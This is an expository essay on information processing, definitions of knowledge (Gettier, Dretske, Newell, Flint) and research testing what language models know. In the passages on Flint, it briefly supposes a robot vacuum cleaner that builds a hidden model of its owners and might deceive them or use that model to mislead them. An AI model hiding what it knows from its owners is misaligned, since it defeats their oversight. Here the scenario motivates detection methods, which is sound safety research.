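Even when a system clearly processes information, the phrase doesn't say which kind of process is at work. A chess program can do at least six different things:

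- Storing keeps a state available for later use. The program holds a file of standard openings.
- Transmitting reproduces a state somewhere else. The program sends its move to an opponent's screen.
- Retrieving uses a cue to find a stored item and returns it unchanged. In a familiar opening, the program looks up the position and plays the listed move.
- Inferring draws a conclusion from what the system already has. From the rules and the position of the pieces, the program works out that the king is in check.
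- Searching generates possibilities and tests them. The program tries out moves and replies and compares the positions they lead to.
- Learning changes the system lastingly, through experience, in a way that improves its later performance. After a series of losses, the program adjusts the numbers it uses to judge positions.

An engineer can separate these by changing the program. Removing the opening file stops it from retrieving openings, but it can still search for moves. Freezing its evaluation numbers stops it from improving, but it still plays as well as before.

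A chess player's moves alone may not reveal the process that produces them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so both opponents face brilliant chess although he only transmits the moves.

The same is true of much simpler tasks. julianrdcosta's blog post *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* compares two devices that multiply one-digit numbers. One works out the product using a circuit of about 1,500 transistors. The other looks it up in a 100-cell memory built from about 3,000 transistors. Both give the same answer for every pair of digits.

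### Block's lookup-table machine

Block applied the idea to conversation. He argued against the view, which many people take from Turing's test, that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever an interrogator types. Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than having more of it than someone else.

Block imagined a team of programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Block calls the machine a "string-searcher", but in the terms above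 it only retrieves stored sentences.

The machine would respond sensibly throughout any hour-long conversation, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. By contrast, he says, a machine that could learn and solve problems would be using its own intelligence, even though engineers had built it. His argument doesn't depend on the programmers. He says the conversation machine would be just as unintelligent if the same tape had come into existence by cosmic accident, because its processing is so elementary. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He doesn't require the process to resemble a human one, and he admits that he can't say much about what "richness" the machine's processing lacks.

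By contrast, Pelczar argues in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that a system's cognitive properties depend only on how its outputs depend on its inputs, whatever the wiring between them. In his version of the example, a computer replaces a person's brain. It receives signals from the body's senses, finds the matching row in a spreadsheet, sends the listed signal to the muscles and opens whichever sheet the row specifies. The body behaves exactly as it did before, so on this kind of view the spreadsheets think.

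Much of this dispute is about the word "intelligent", because both sides agree about what the table does. The difference between the table and Aunt Bertha can be ignored when predicting only the next hour of conversation, but it matters for explaining the replies and for knowing what will happen after that hour, when the table runs out and Aunt Bertha can keep talking.

### Could the table exist?

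Block roughly estimated the table's size. There are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and he supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation a physically possible table could sustain. At 5 bits per word and 200 words a minute, speech carries about 16.7 bits a second. There are therefore about 2^(16.7t) possible conversations lasting t seconds. If the table needs at least one bit for each, a store of N bits lasts at most

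t = log₂(N) / 16.7 seconds

Shieber first imagined a store the size of the universe with one bit in every Planck volume, a cube with sides of about 10⁻³⁵ metres. It would hold about 10¹⁸⁴ bits and last 37 seconds, or 27 once he allowed for the time signals take to cross it. A store one mile in radius, with a more realistic terabit in each cubic centimetre, would last 5.6 seconds. Doubling the size of any store adds only 0.06 seconds.

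Block answers that the table only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants this and amends the criterion so that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything without needing storage that grows exponentially with the conversation's length. Since no physical system could have that much storage, one that reliably passes long tests must be doing something other than looking up complete conversations. Block had already objected that a similar amendment concedes his point, because it sets a condition on the internal process.

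Input-output behaviour can therefore be strong evidence about a process even if it doesn't define intelligence. But Shieber's calculation only rules out a complete lookup table. Block suggested that a smaller table combined with conversational tricks might do as well as an ordinary, easily bored person. Similarly, a chess program can retrieve its first fifteen moves from storage and search for the rest. To find out which process produced a good move, a tester has to use positions the program could not have stored.

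### Is intelligence simply information processing?

Some researchers define intelligence as information processing. Diamant (2010), in *Not only a lack of right definitions*, calls it a system's "ability to process information" and applies this to everything from bacteria to robots, though he means information in the form of a story. Gershenson (2021), in *Intelligence as information processing*, calls an agent intelligent if it transforms information to increase its "satisfaction", a number from 0 to 1 that represents how far it has fulfilled its goals. An observer decides what the agent's goals are and where the agent begins and ends. This definition includes plants, insect swarms and bacterial colonies.

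This breadth is deliberate and has some benefits. Researchers can describe a brain and an ant colony in the same terms, although the colony has no central organ for thinking. Gershenson also uses the definition to frame hypotheses about evolution. He expects more complex environments to favour more complex information processing, but notes that individuals may lose some abilities when they can leave the work to their group. These hypotheses suggest that the definition is somewhat fruitful in Carnap's sense.

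However, it is too broad as an account of what people mean by intelligence. A thermostat transforms a temperature reading into a signal that brings the room closer to 20 degrees, so it counts as intelligent if an observer gives it that goal. Block's table counts as intelligent if its goal is to keep a conversation going. Satisfaction scores don't help rank these systems either, because they depend on how hard the goals are. The thermostat scores 1 when the room is at the right temperature, while a grandmaster who wanted to win but drew scores less.

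Letting the observer choose goals also raises a version of Searle's problem again. An observer could give a melting ice cube the goal of becoming water, and Gershenson's broad notion of information offers no clear reason to exclude it. Piccinini's account would exclude the ice cube because it has no computing function, but it would include Block's table because matching stored strings is ordinary digital computation. Anyone who wants to exclude the table too has to say which further process intelligence requires, such as inference or learning.

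## Knowledge: from justified belief to information that can be used

Inference and learning, two of the processes that Block's conversation machine lacks, are both ways of gaining knowledge, so an account of intelligence that requires them also needs an account of knowledge. Philosophers have mostly asked what it takes for a person to know that something is true. Their traditional answer is that the person must believe it with good reason and be right. But someone who happens to read the correct time from a stopped clock, with good reason to trust it, meets these conditions and still doesn't seem to know the time.

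### Justified true belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* concerns sentences of the form "S knows that P", where S is a person and P is a proposition, such as "the shop is open". On the traditional definition, S knows that P if P is true, S believes P, and S is justified in believing P. So nobody can know that the shop is open when it is shut, and someone who believes for no reason that the number of stars is even does not know it, even if they happen to be right.

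In 1963, Edmund Gettier published a paper showing that a belief can be justified and true and still not be knowledge. In an example from Bertrand Russell, a traveller looks at a station clock that has always kept good time. It correctly shows three o'clock, but it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a true belief and a good reason for it, yet she is right only by luck.

Philosophers spent the following decades looking for a fourth condition. Some required that the belief not depend on a false premise, and others that the fact and the belief be causally connected. Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that this kind of repair would keep failing, and gave a recipe for new counterexamples. It starts with a false belief that meets both the justification condition and the extra condition, then changes the story so that the belief is true by luck. The recipe works whenever a belief can meet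 those two conditions and still be false.

### Reliable processes and Dretske's information

Reliabilism is the view that whether a belief is justified, or counts as knowledge, depends on whether the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Frank Ramsey proposed an early version around 1930, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea then received little attention until the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) attributes part of its appeal to the prospect of explaining knowledge in naturalistic terms. An investigator can count how often a process gives the right answer without first deciding what a good reason is. This makes reliabilism easier to apply to animals and machines, which may be unable to give reasons.

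Reliabilists have difficulty saying which process produced a belief. A traveller who glances at a stopped station clock is reading a station clock, which is a reliable way to tell the time, but is also reading a stopped clock, which is not. A reliabilist needs a rule for choosing between the two descriptions. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

Fred Dretske used information theory to give a more exact answer in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. On his definition, a signal carries the information that P if P is certain given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but not given that knowledge alone. Someone knows that P if the information that P causes their belief. The stopped clock shows three whatever the time is, so it carries no information about the time, and the traveller doesn't know that it is three.

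Requiring certainty is far stricter than requiring some mutual information. The clerk who misrecords one coin toss in ten still provides information about each toss in Shannon's sense. But a note reading "heads" makes heads only 90 per cent likely, so on Dretske's definition it does not carry the information that the coin landed heads. Dretske required certainty so that information would survive being passed on. If 90 per cent were enough, the information could be lost when a second clerk copied the note with the same accuracy, because the copy would be right only 82 per cent of the time.

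This strictness is a problem because almost no real signal makes anything certain. Dretske responded by treating some possibilities as fixed background conditions, so a voltmeter can carry information about a voltage even if its user has not checked for a weakened spring. But somebody then has to decide which possibilities can be ignored. The definition also fits mathematics poorly. A theorem has probability 1 before anyone proves it, so no signal can raise its probability, yet people do learn theorems.

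### Knowing how

People also know how to swim and how to ride a bicycle, and philosophers still dispute whether this kind of knowledge consists of knowing truths. Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that it does not. If acting intelligently always required first consulting a proposition, he reasoned, then consulting it intelligently would require consulting another proposition, and so on without end. Jason Stanley and others reply that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing a truth about some way of riding, namely that it is a way to ride a bicycle, and that a person can apply this knowledge without stopping to consult it.

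The difference matters for machines because engineers may find a skill in one without finding any stored statement that corresponds to it. Daniel Dennett described a chess program designer who complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark helped people predict the rival's play, but its code contained no statement to that effect. The tendency came from the way the program's many rules worked together.

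### Newell's knowledge level

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, defined knowledge in terms of this kind of attribution in the early 1980s. Engineers can describe a computer as a set of circuits or, more abstractly, as a program that manipulates symbols. Newell added a "knowledge level" above the program, where a description includes only the system's goals, the actions open to it and what it knows. At this level, the system chooses an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer must attribute to the system to predict its behaviour from this principle.

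A person who wants milk and walks to the corner shop presumably knows that the shop sells it. That knowledge explains the walk without any theory of how brains store facts, and the same kind of explanation works equally well for a delivery robot. It also applies to Dennett's chess program, because Newell did not require knowledge to exist anywhere as a sentence.

But the principle describes an ideal system, which acts on everything that follows from what it knows. On this account, anyone who knows the rules of chess would also know the best move in every position, since the rules determine it, but no actual player does. Newell recognised that a real system has to store its knowledge and retrieve the relevant part in time, and he assigned both tasks to the symbol level. The knowledge level is therefore a good approximation for easy problems, where a system can reach the relevant conclusions,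 but a poor one for hard problems.

An observer must also settle what a system's goals are before attributing knowledge to it. A program that gives away its queen may know too little about chess, or it may know a great deal and be trying to lose. Because the observer works from behaviour, Block's table would count, for at least an hour, as knowing everything that can be inferred from Aunt Bertha's replies.

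### What would knowledge be, physically?

In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), Alex Flint, an independent AI safety researcher, wanted a definition of knowledge that starts from the inside of a system. Flint gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that unexpectedly builds a model of its owners' psychology. The owners would want to know about this model before the robot acted on it. Questioning the robot or watching how it behaves would not help if it was trying to deceive them.

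Flint imagined a sealed shipping container full of animals, plants and computers. Someone points to one region of it and says that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint asked what would have to be physically true for this claim to be right, without assuming that the region contained an agent or a computer, or that he knew how it encoded anything. He tried four definitions and found a counterexample to each.

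His first was resemblance, meaning that knowledge accumulates in a region when the region comes to look more like its surroundings. This works for a paper map, on which the marks for two towns lie in the same direction from each other as the towns do. It fails for the same map in computer memory, which looks nothing like the land it maps. Allowing any translation between memory states and places would make the computer's map count as knowledge, but everything else would count too, because Putnam's rock can match anything if the interpreter may group its states at will.

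### Mutual information and the level of description

Mutual information avoids the problem of encoding. Suppose a computer with a camera searches the container for an object and records its position. An experimenter repeats the search many times with the object in different places and examines the computer after each run. The computer's final state will depend on where the object was, whatever code it uses to store the position.

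However, the light that reaches the camera also hits the computer's case. Photons excite electrons and break chemical bonds there, so the case acquires mutual information with the object's position too. A rock orbiting the Earth likewise accumulates information about human affairs from reflected light. Flint took this to show that a definition of knowledge must also consider whether anything can access and use the information.

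A record can correlate perfectly with events and still be false. If a clerk writes "tails" for every head and "heads" for every tail, every note is false, yet each provides one full bit of information about its toss, the most possible.

Some readers of Flint's article defended mutual information. One commenter, duck_master, argued that it is "basically the right definition" of knowledge about the world, and that the rock does know about human affairs. On this view, what an object knows depends on the level of description. An investigator who examined the rock as a quantum object could in principle recover human affairs from it. One who examined it as ordinary stone would learn only roughly what chemicals it contained, how they had formed, and where its largest cracks were. When another commenter asked how knowledge could then ever be absent, duck_master answered that knowledge of a particular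 fact can be absent, but knowledge as a whole cannot.

The point about levels is a good one. An engineer who records only whether each memory cell is on or off can still read the object's position, but the position can't be recovered from a description of the computer's case that leaves out individual electrons. The claim that rocks know things is harder to accept. It gives up most of the similarity to ordinary use that Carnap asked for, and it would not help the owners of the vacuum cleaner, since almost every object in their house would count as knowing about them.

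duck_master then suggested that knowledge is actionable when its representation is simple enough for an agent to use. A computer that stored only cryptographic hashes, which are scrambled fingerprints of data, would have information about everything it had observed but could not act on it without breaking the code. Flint doubted that simplicity was enough. Notches on a piece of wood can record the moon's path very simply, but they don't give anyone the power that a textbook of Newtonian mechanics does.

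Chloe Thompson, another commenter, proposed a version that uses Kolmogorov complexity. If x is a fact and r is the state of a region, the region's knowledge of x is

K(x) − K(x|r)

where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and K(x|r) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given r. This applies to a single object, such as an inscribed stone from space, without any repeated trials. But it would also count a dot that somebody put on a map at random and that happened to mark the right place, which is Gettier's problem again. Thompson accepted that result, but soon noticed a different fault. Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on computing time, so her measure doesn't register how hard the information is to extract.

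### Digital layers and the video camera

Flint's third attempt, in *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, made the level of description part of the definition. A digital abstraction layer groups a system's detailed physical states so that the current group is enough to predict the next. Most groupings don't allow this. The on and off states of computer memory form such a layer, because an engineer can use them to predict the computer's next step without tracking individual electrons. The four bases of DNA form another, with two bits per base.

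Under this definition, knowledge is mutual information between the states of such a layer and the detailed state of the whole system. The computer's memory qualifies, but the marks that stray photons leave on its case do not.

A video camera that records everything also qualifies, and it scores at least as well as a computer that turns the same footage into a model of the camera's surroundings. By the data processing inequality, the model cannot contain more information about the surroundings than the footage, and it usually contains less because it omits detail. Yet people who built such a model would normally say they had gained knowledge by doing so. Flint would be mildly concerned to find that his vacuum cleaner had stored its sensor data, and much more concerned to find that it had derived a sophisticated theory of psychology from the data.

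A commenter also found a mathematical fault. Since the detailed state of the whole system determines the state of the layer, the mutual information between them equals the layer's entropy. A disk full of random bits would therefore score as highly as a disk full of footage. Flint conceded the point. Measuring the layer's mutual information with only the rest of the container would exclude the random disk, but it would also exclude a computer that uses a microscope to map its own processor, and Flint wanted to count that as gaining knowledge.

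### Shaping action, and the map that sank

Flint's fourth definition, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), concerns how knowledge affects performance. In his example, a computer has to find a satellite and has only enough power to send it one message. At first, the computer would do about equally well wherever the satellite was. As it makes observations, it commits to one position, so it will do very well if the satellite is there and badly if it is not. Gaining knowledge therefore makes the computer's success depend more on how the world actually is.

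One way to test how much a system has learned about an environment is to move it suddenly to a similar one and compare its performance there with what it would have achieved if it had started there. The more its performance suffers from the move, the more it had learned about the first environment. A self-driving go-kart that plans its turns will do badly if somebody replaces a right-hand bend with a left-hand one at the last moment. A go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects itself will do no worse than usual, even if it also records everything on a hard drive. The test therefore correctly doesn't count those unused recordings as knowledge.

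However, it can wrongly classify other lasting effects as knowledge. For example, a go-kart that has worn out its tyres on a rough track will do worse on a smooth track than if it had started there, although it has learned nothing.

Flint's own counterexample was a ship whose crew draw an accurate map of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depended on the map, so by the test there was no knowledge, but anyone who had gone aboard would have seen knowledge accumulating. One commenter, Pattern, saw no problem, because the crew acquired information and then lost it. Flint answered that he needed a definition that would let him detect the vacuum cleaner's model of human psychology whether or not the machine ever acted on it.

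Charlie Steiner thought that people call the map knowledge because they expect that someone nearby can read it. Predicting this from the map's atoms alone would produce odd results, so an investigator also has to describe the potential readers. Chris_Leong similarly argued that a collection of particles represents something only within an interpretive frame, and doubted that knowledge independent of goals would have a neat definition. Flint agreed that knowledge exists with respect to a goal, but asked whether there was really no objective difference between an ordinary rock and an alien artefact that carried deep truths about the universe in a form any intelligent species could decode.

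John Wentworth (johnswentworth) models lack of information as a constraint on action, which helps explain the ship example. A medieval smith who cannot tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them alike. A note identifying each kind removes that constraint and gives him more choices, even if he never works the iron. The ship's map likewise allowed the crew to steer differently for different coastlines. The storm kept them from using it, but that does not show that they lacked knowledge. The sunken map therefore refutes a definition of knowledge based only on the actions a system takes, but not one based on the actions available to it.

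### Scrambling the correlations

An earlier proposal combines information with its effects. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, defined semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to go on existing. They measure continued existence by a "viability function", for which they mainly use the negative of the system's Shannon entropy. The reasoning is that an organism can stay alive in only a tiny fraction of the states its matter could be in. The test has four steps:

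1. Choose a system, an environment, a period of time and a probability distribution over their starting states.
2. Work out the system's viability at the end of the period.
3. Scramble some of the initial correlation between system and environment, leave the way they behave unchanged, and work out the viability again.
4. Find the scrambling that removes the most mutual information without changing viability. The mutual information that remains is the semantic information.

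Swapping rocks between fields doesn't make them more likely to crumble within a year, so a rock's information about its field does almost nothing to help it last. The same is true of a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air. But a bird that remembers where it hid food will probably do worse in an unfamiliar forest. If a system has one bit about which of two places contains its food and 1,000 bits about irrelevant matters, the test counts only the bit about food.

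Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent in the middle of a row of five locations. Food is equally likely to be at any of them, and the agent starts by knowing which one, so it has log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information. It can immediately eat food at its own location or either neighbouring one. It therefore only needs to know whether the food is at the far left, the far right or somewhere in between, which takes 1.37 bits. The remaining 0.95 bits make no difference to its survival.

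Their paper predates Flint's articles, but its test applies to his cases and resolves two of them. Scrambling the traces of light in a computer's case doesn't shorten the computer's life, and scrambling the footage on a recorder doesn't normally harm the recorder. So by this test neither has semantic information, however much mutual information it has. One can also apply the test without knowing how a system encodes anything.

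The case of the sunken map is harder because the answer depends on which ships the chosen distribution covers. If it covers a whole fleet, some ships survive and accurate maps help them, so the maps contain semantic information. The same map contains none if the distribution covers only ships that are certain to sink within the hour.

The vacuum cleaner case is a more serious problem for the test. A detailed model of its owners might not help keep the machine running, in which case scrambling the model would not reduce the machine's viability, and the model would not count as semantic information. People also know many things that don't help them survive, such as who won a medieval battle.

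Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow a system's information to have a negative value, which they consider an advantage and interpret as misrepresentation. Their example is a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. But accurate information can also shorten a life. A honeybee that correctly locates an intruder may sting it and die, and would have lived if someone had scrambled the information. The value is positive if the system is the colony instead of the bee, but the information is equally accurate in both cases.

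These objections count against the definition as an account of knowledge, but it was not intended as one. *Not All Structure and Dynamics Are Equal* recommends studying meaning through whatever keeps a system in existence, partly because this avoids assuming that meaning must be propositional or epistemic. The definition has proved useful elsewhere. *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life* applies it to synthetic cells, and *The Natural Philosophy of Economic Information* extends it to include evolutionary history.

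The scrambling procedure can also measure how information contributes to goals other than survival. An investigator could scramble what the vacuum cleaner has stored about its owners and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting their movements, avoiding them or persuading them to leave a door open. Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately avoided goals assigned by a scientist, because these make the information meaningful to the scientist and not to the system. They admit that the scientist also chooses the viability function, but argue that a system must stay in existence to reach almost any goal. Assigned goals are no disadvantage in studying what a machine could do with its information, provided the investigator states them.

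### What survives the counterexamples

Knowing that something is the case still requires that it be true and that one has not come to believe it merely by luck. A record can correlate with the facts and still be false, as when a clerk reverses every result. A stopped clock sometimes shows the right time, even though its reading does not correlate with the time at all. A skill such as swimming requires reliable success instead.

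The information must also be accessible, so that the system can find and use it with the time and computing power it has. The computer's case lacks this accessibility, and requiring it removes the all-knowing chess players from Newell's account. The commenter duck_master gave the example of 384,384 × 20,201. The answer followed from arithmetic duck_master already knew, but duck_master did not know it before using a calculator. Accessibility depends on the reader. A chemistry textbook contains knowledge for a student who can read it, though the book cannot answer a question, and a reader with unlimited computing time might get the same chemistry from a stone. Tests of what an AI model knows must also specify the reader, because a model may use a fact in one setting and fail to produce it in another.

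Finally, the information has to be useful for some range of goals. A frog snaps at small black spots, which are usually flies. Its information about the spot is accessible and true often enough, but may serve only that one response. A person who knows where the fly is can catch it, avoid it or tell someone else. Counterexamples don't settle how wide the range must be, so anyone who claims that a system knows something should specify what the system could use it for. A vacuum cleaner with a year of video may have more information about its owner than one with a small model of his habits, but the second could use its model tonight to stay out of his way, predict when he will go out or mislead him.

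## When a language model can be said to know something

A chatbot that says platypuses are mammals is right, but it could have produced the same words by guessing or by repeating a memorised sentence. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into tests for large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. They tried some of the tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and found that it knew platypuses are mammals under two of the definitions but not under a third.

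### Five definitions and a platypus

In these tests, a model believes a claim if it has high confidence in it compared with the alternatives. For example, the claim might be that platypuses are mammals, and an alternative that they are reptiles.

| Definition | What it requires | Possible test | Platypus result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | p is true, and the model believes p, everything p implies and nothing that contradicts p | Ask about p and a sample of its consequences | Fail |
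| Justified true belief | p is true, and the model believes it with a justification | Check the model's reasoning, or find training text that states p | Pass |
| Predictive belief | The model probably believes p and its relevant consequences, and they are true | As for coherent belief, but only for relevant consequences and with some errors allowed | Pass |
| Virtuous belief | p is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | None agreed; researchers might trace p to sources the model can tell are reliable | Not tested |
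| Basic knowledge | p is in the model's store of knowledge, a notion with no further analysis | Find the store, or count everything the model asserts | Not tested |

Llama answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, that they lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model failed the test of coherent belief. It passed the predictive test because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly every mammal. When the researchers asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model mentioned fur, milk and warm blood, and they accepted this as a justification.

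It is not clear that the model failed. "Mammals do not lay eggs" can be a generalisation with exceptions, like "birds fly", and the model's explanation did mention that some mammals lay eggs. A zoologist might give the same answers. Taken literally, the definition also requires believing everything that p implies, which no person does either.

The model's pass on justification is also doubtful, because it wrote its explanation in reply to a separate prompt, and the reasoning in that explanation may not have produced the original answer. Researchers could instead look for a source in the training data, but *LUMOS* (2026) found that studies of model knowledge rarely check what a model saw in training, which it rightly treats as a gap in the field.

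Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. They asked whether language models had knowledge at that time. Among the philosophers, 54 per cent said no and 11 per cent said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31 per cent said no and 34 per cent said yes, a difference of about one person. In both groups, more people thought models could have knowledge in theory than thought they already had it, with 24 per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists saying it was possible.

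These opinions are from 2024, about the models of that time, and come from volunteers recruited largely through mailing lists. The answers about definitions have dated less. About half the computer scientists accepted true belief as knowledge, while about half the philosophers rejected it. The virtue definition was popular with both groups, at 57 and 62 per cent, although nobody has settled how to test a model for it.

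### What a model encodes and what it says

A model may contain information that its answers do not reveal. To measure this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. They paired every right answer to a question with every plausible wrong one and calculated

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs

The ranking can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability it gives each answer, or from a probe. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if the probe's ranking gives a clearly higher K than any ranking based on outputs.

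One of their questions asked which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The two right answers and four wrong ones made eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probabilities ranked three of these pairs correctly. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

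The full study asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model. On average, K was 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best output score, but the gap was 14 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for Gemma. For 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

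Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most such knowledge is not really hidden. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe identified the valid one about 96 per cent of the time. Comparing the gaps between the model's own scores for YES and NO identified it 89 per cent of the time. The gap was usually wider for valid conclusions, but YES always scored higher than NO. Requiring a wider gap before counting an answer as YES raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect.

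A misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because moving the threshold does not change how the answers are ranked. However, Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote their own answers, ten features of the visible text predicted which answers were correct at least as well as hidden states did. A probe may therefore be detecting what correct answers tend to look like. Comparing different answers to the same question makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

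Some evidence suggests that a model's hidden states hold information specific to that model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own hidden states predicted its success on factual questions better than other models' hidden states did, though not in mathematics. But hidden states may add little to what is already visible. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding them to error detectors raised scores by 0.002 to 0.06, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

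*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal states predict whether its answer is correct at most about three percentage points better than features of the prompt do. It suggests this is because correctness depends on how the answer relates to the world, which a model need not represent. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that internal states mostly reflect whether a model is recalling something rather than whether the result is true.

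### Right once, or right from every direction

Researchers can also look for stored facts without examining a model's internals. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, one being that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They tested 13 models on these facts, asking each question eight times. A model "encodes" a fact if, when given the passage that leads up to it, the model is right more than half the time in at least one of two formats. It "knows" the fact if it is right more than half the time on each of four questions asked without the passage. For the Oasis fact, two differently worded questions ask where the band first played, and two ask which band first played at the Boardwalk.

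GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which their makers have since replaced, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when they had to answer immediately and 11 to 12 per cent when they could reason first. The facts involve a single step, so there was little to work out. Calderon and colleagues think the reasoning mainly helped the models find what they had stored, because it helped them recall far more of the encoded facts than of the others.

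Rewording a question made no significant difference to overall scores in any of 104 comparisons, though a model's answers about individual facts may still have changed. Reversing the question mattered more. GPT-5 recalled 83 per cent of the facts it had encoded when asked in the original direction and 74 per cent when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than the originals, so the models could recognise answers that they failed to produce.

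People have the same trouble. A fan who can say where Oasis first played may not think of the band when they hear the club's name, but few people would conclude that the fan doesn't know the fact. The "knows" test is strict in this respect, while the "encodes" test is lenient because the passage gives the model about a hundred words of help. Calderon and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Inside-Out*, suggest that a model may be able to express some apparently hidden knowledge only in the right context.

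### Facts and other people's beliefs

A model that can state a fact may still confuse whether it is true with whether somebody believes it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests for this confusion with prompts such as "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer is yes, whether or not p is true.

The published version of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o correctly acknowledged the user's belief 98.2 per cent of the time when the belief was true and 64.4 per cent when it was false. For DeepSeek R1, accuracy fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4. According to Nature Asia's press release of the same title (2025), models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief. The press release also gives models released since May 2024 an accuracy of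 about 91 per cent at checking facts, so ignorance of the facts was not the main problem.

Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that newer models were 95 per cent accurate on false beliefs attributed to someone else, but only 62.6 per cent accurate when the user stated the belief in the first person. A model with no grasp of false belief should fail in both cases. The gap looks more like a tendency to correct users, which is still a serious fault if a doctor needs to record what a patient believes.

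Later models have improved at related tasks. A LessWrong post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reports a test in which a model must answer several kinds of questions about what people in a conversation know and believe. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 for getting every kind right, compared with 12.3 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 87.5 for humans.

A model can correctly answer a question about what its character can perceive and still fail to act on the answer. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), models played characters who could not hear a remark or read a private message, but often had those characters use the information anyway. The net rate of such use was 60.7 percentage points even when the model had correctly answered a question about what the character could perceive.

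### Does a model have beliefs at all?

Almost all philosophers hold that knowing something involves believing it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes an easy argument from this view that models have beliefs: they know that Paris is the capital of France, so they must believe it. A sceptic can instead argue that models have no beliefs and therefore know nothing.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside the model for something that marks sentences as true or false. They set four conditions for calling it a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

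- Accuracy. On settled questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, the marks are mostly right.
- Coherence. A sentence and its negation get opposite marks, and rewordings get the same one.
- Uniformity. The same code for truth works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use. The model relies on the marks in deciding what to output.

Accuracy alone is too weak a criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier examined a probe that classified common facts with over 80 per cent accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, so the probe had found something other than truth. Other researchers found that models encode truth differently in positive and negative statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity.

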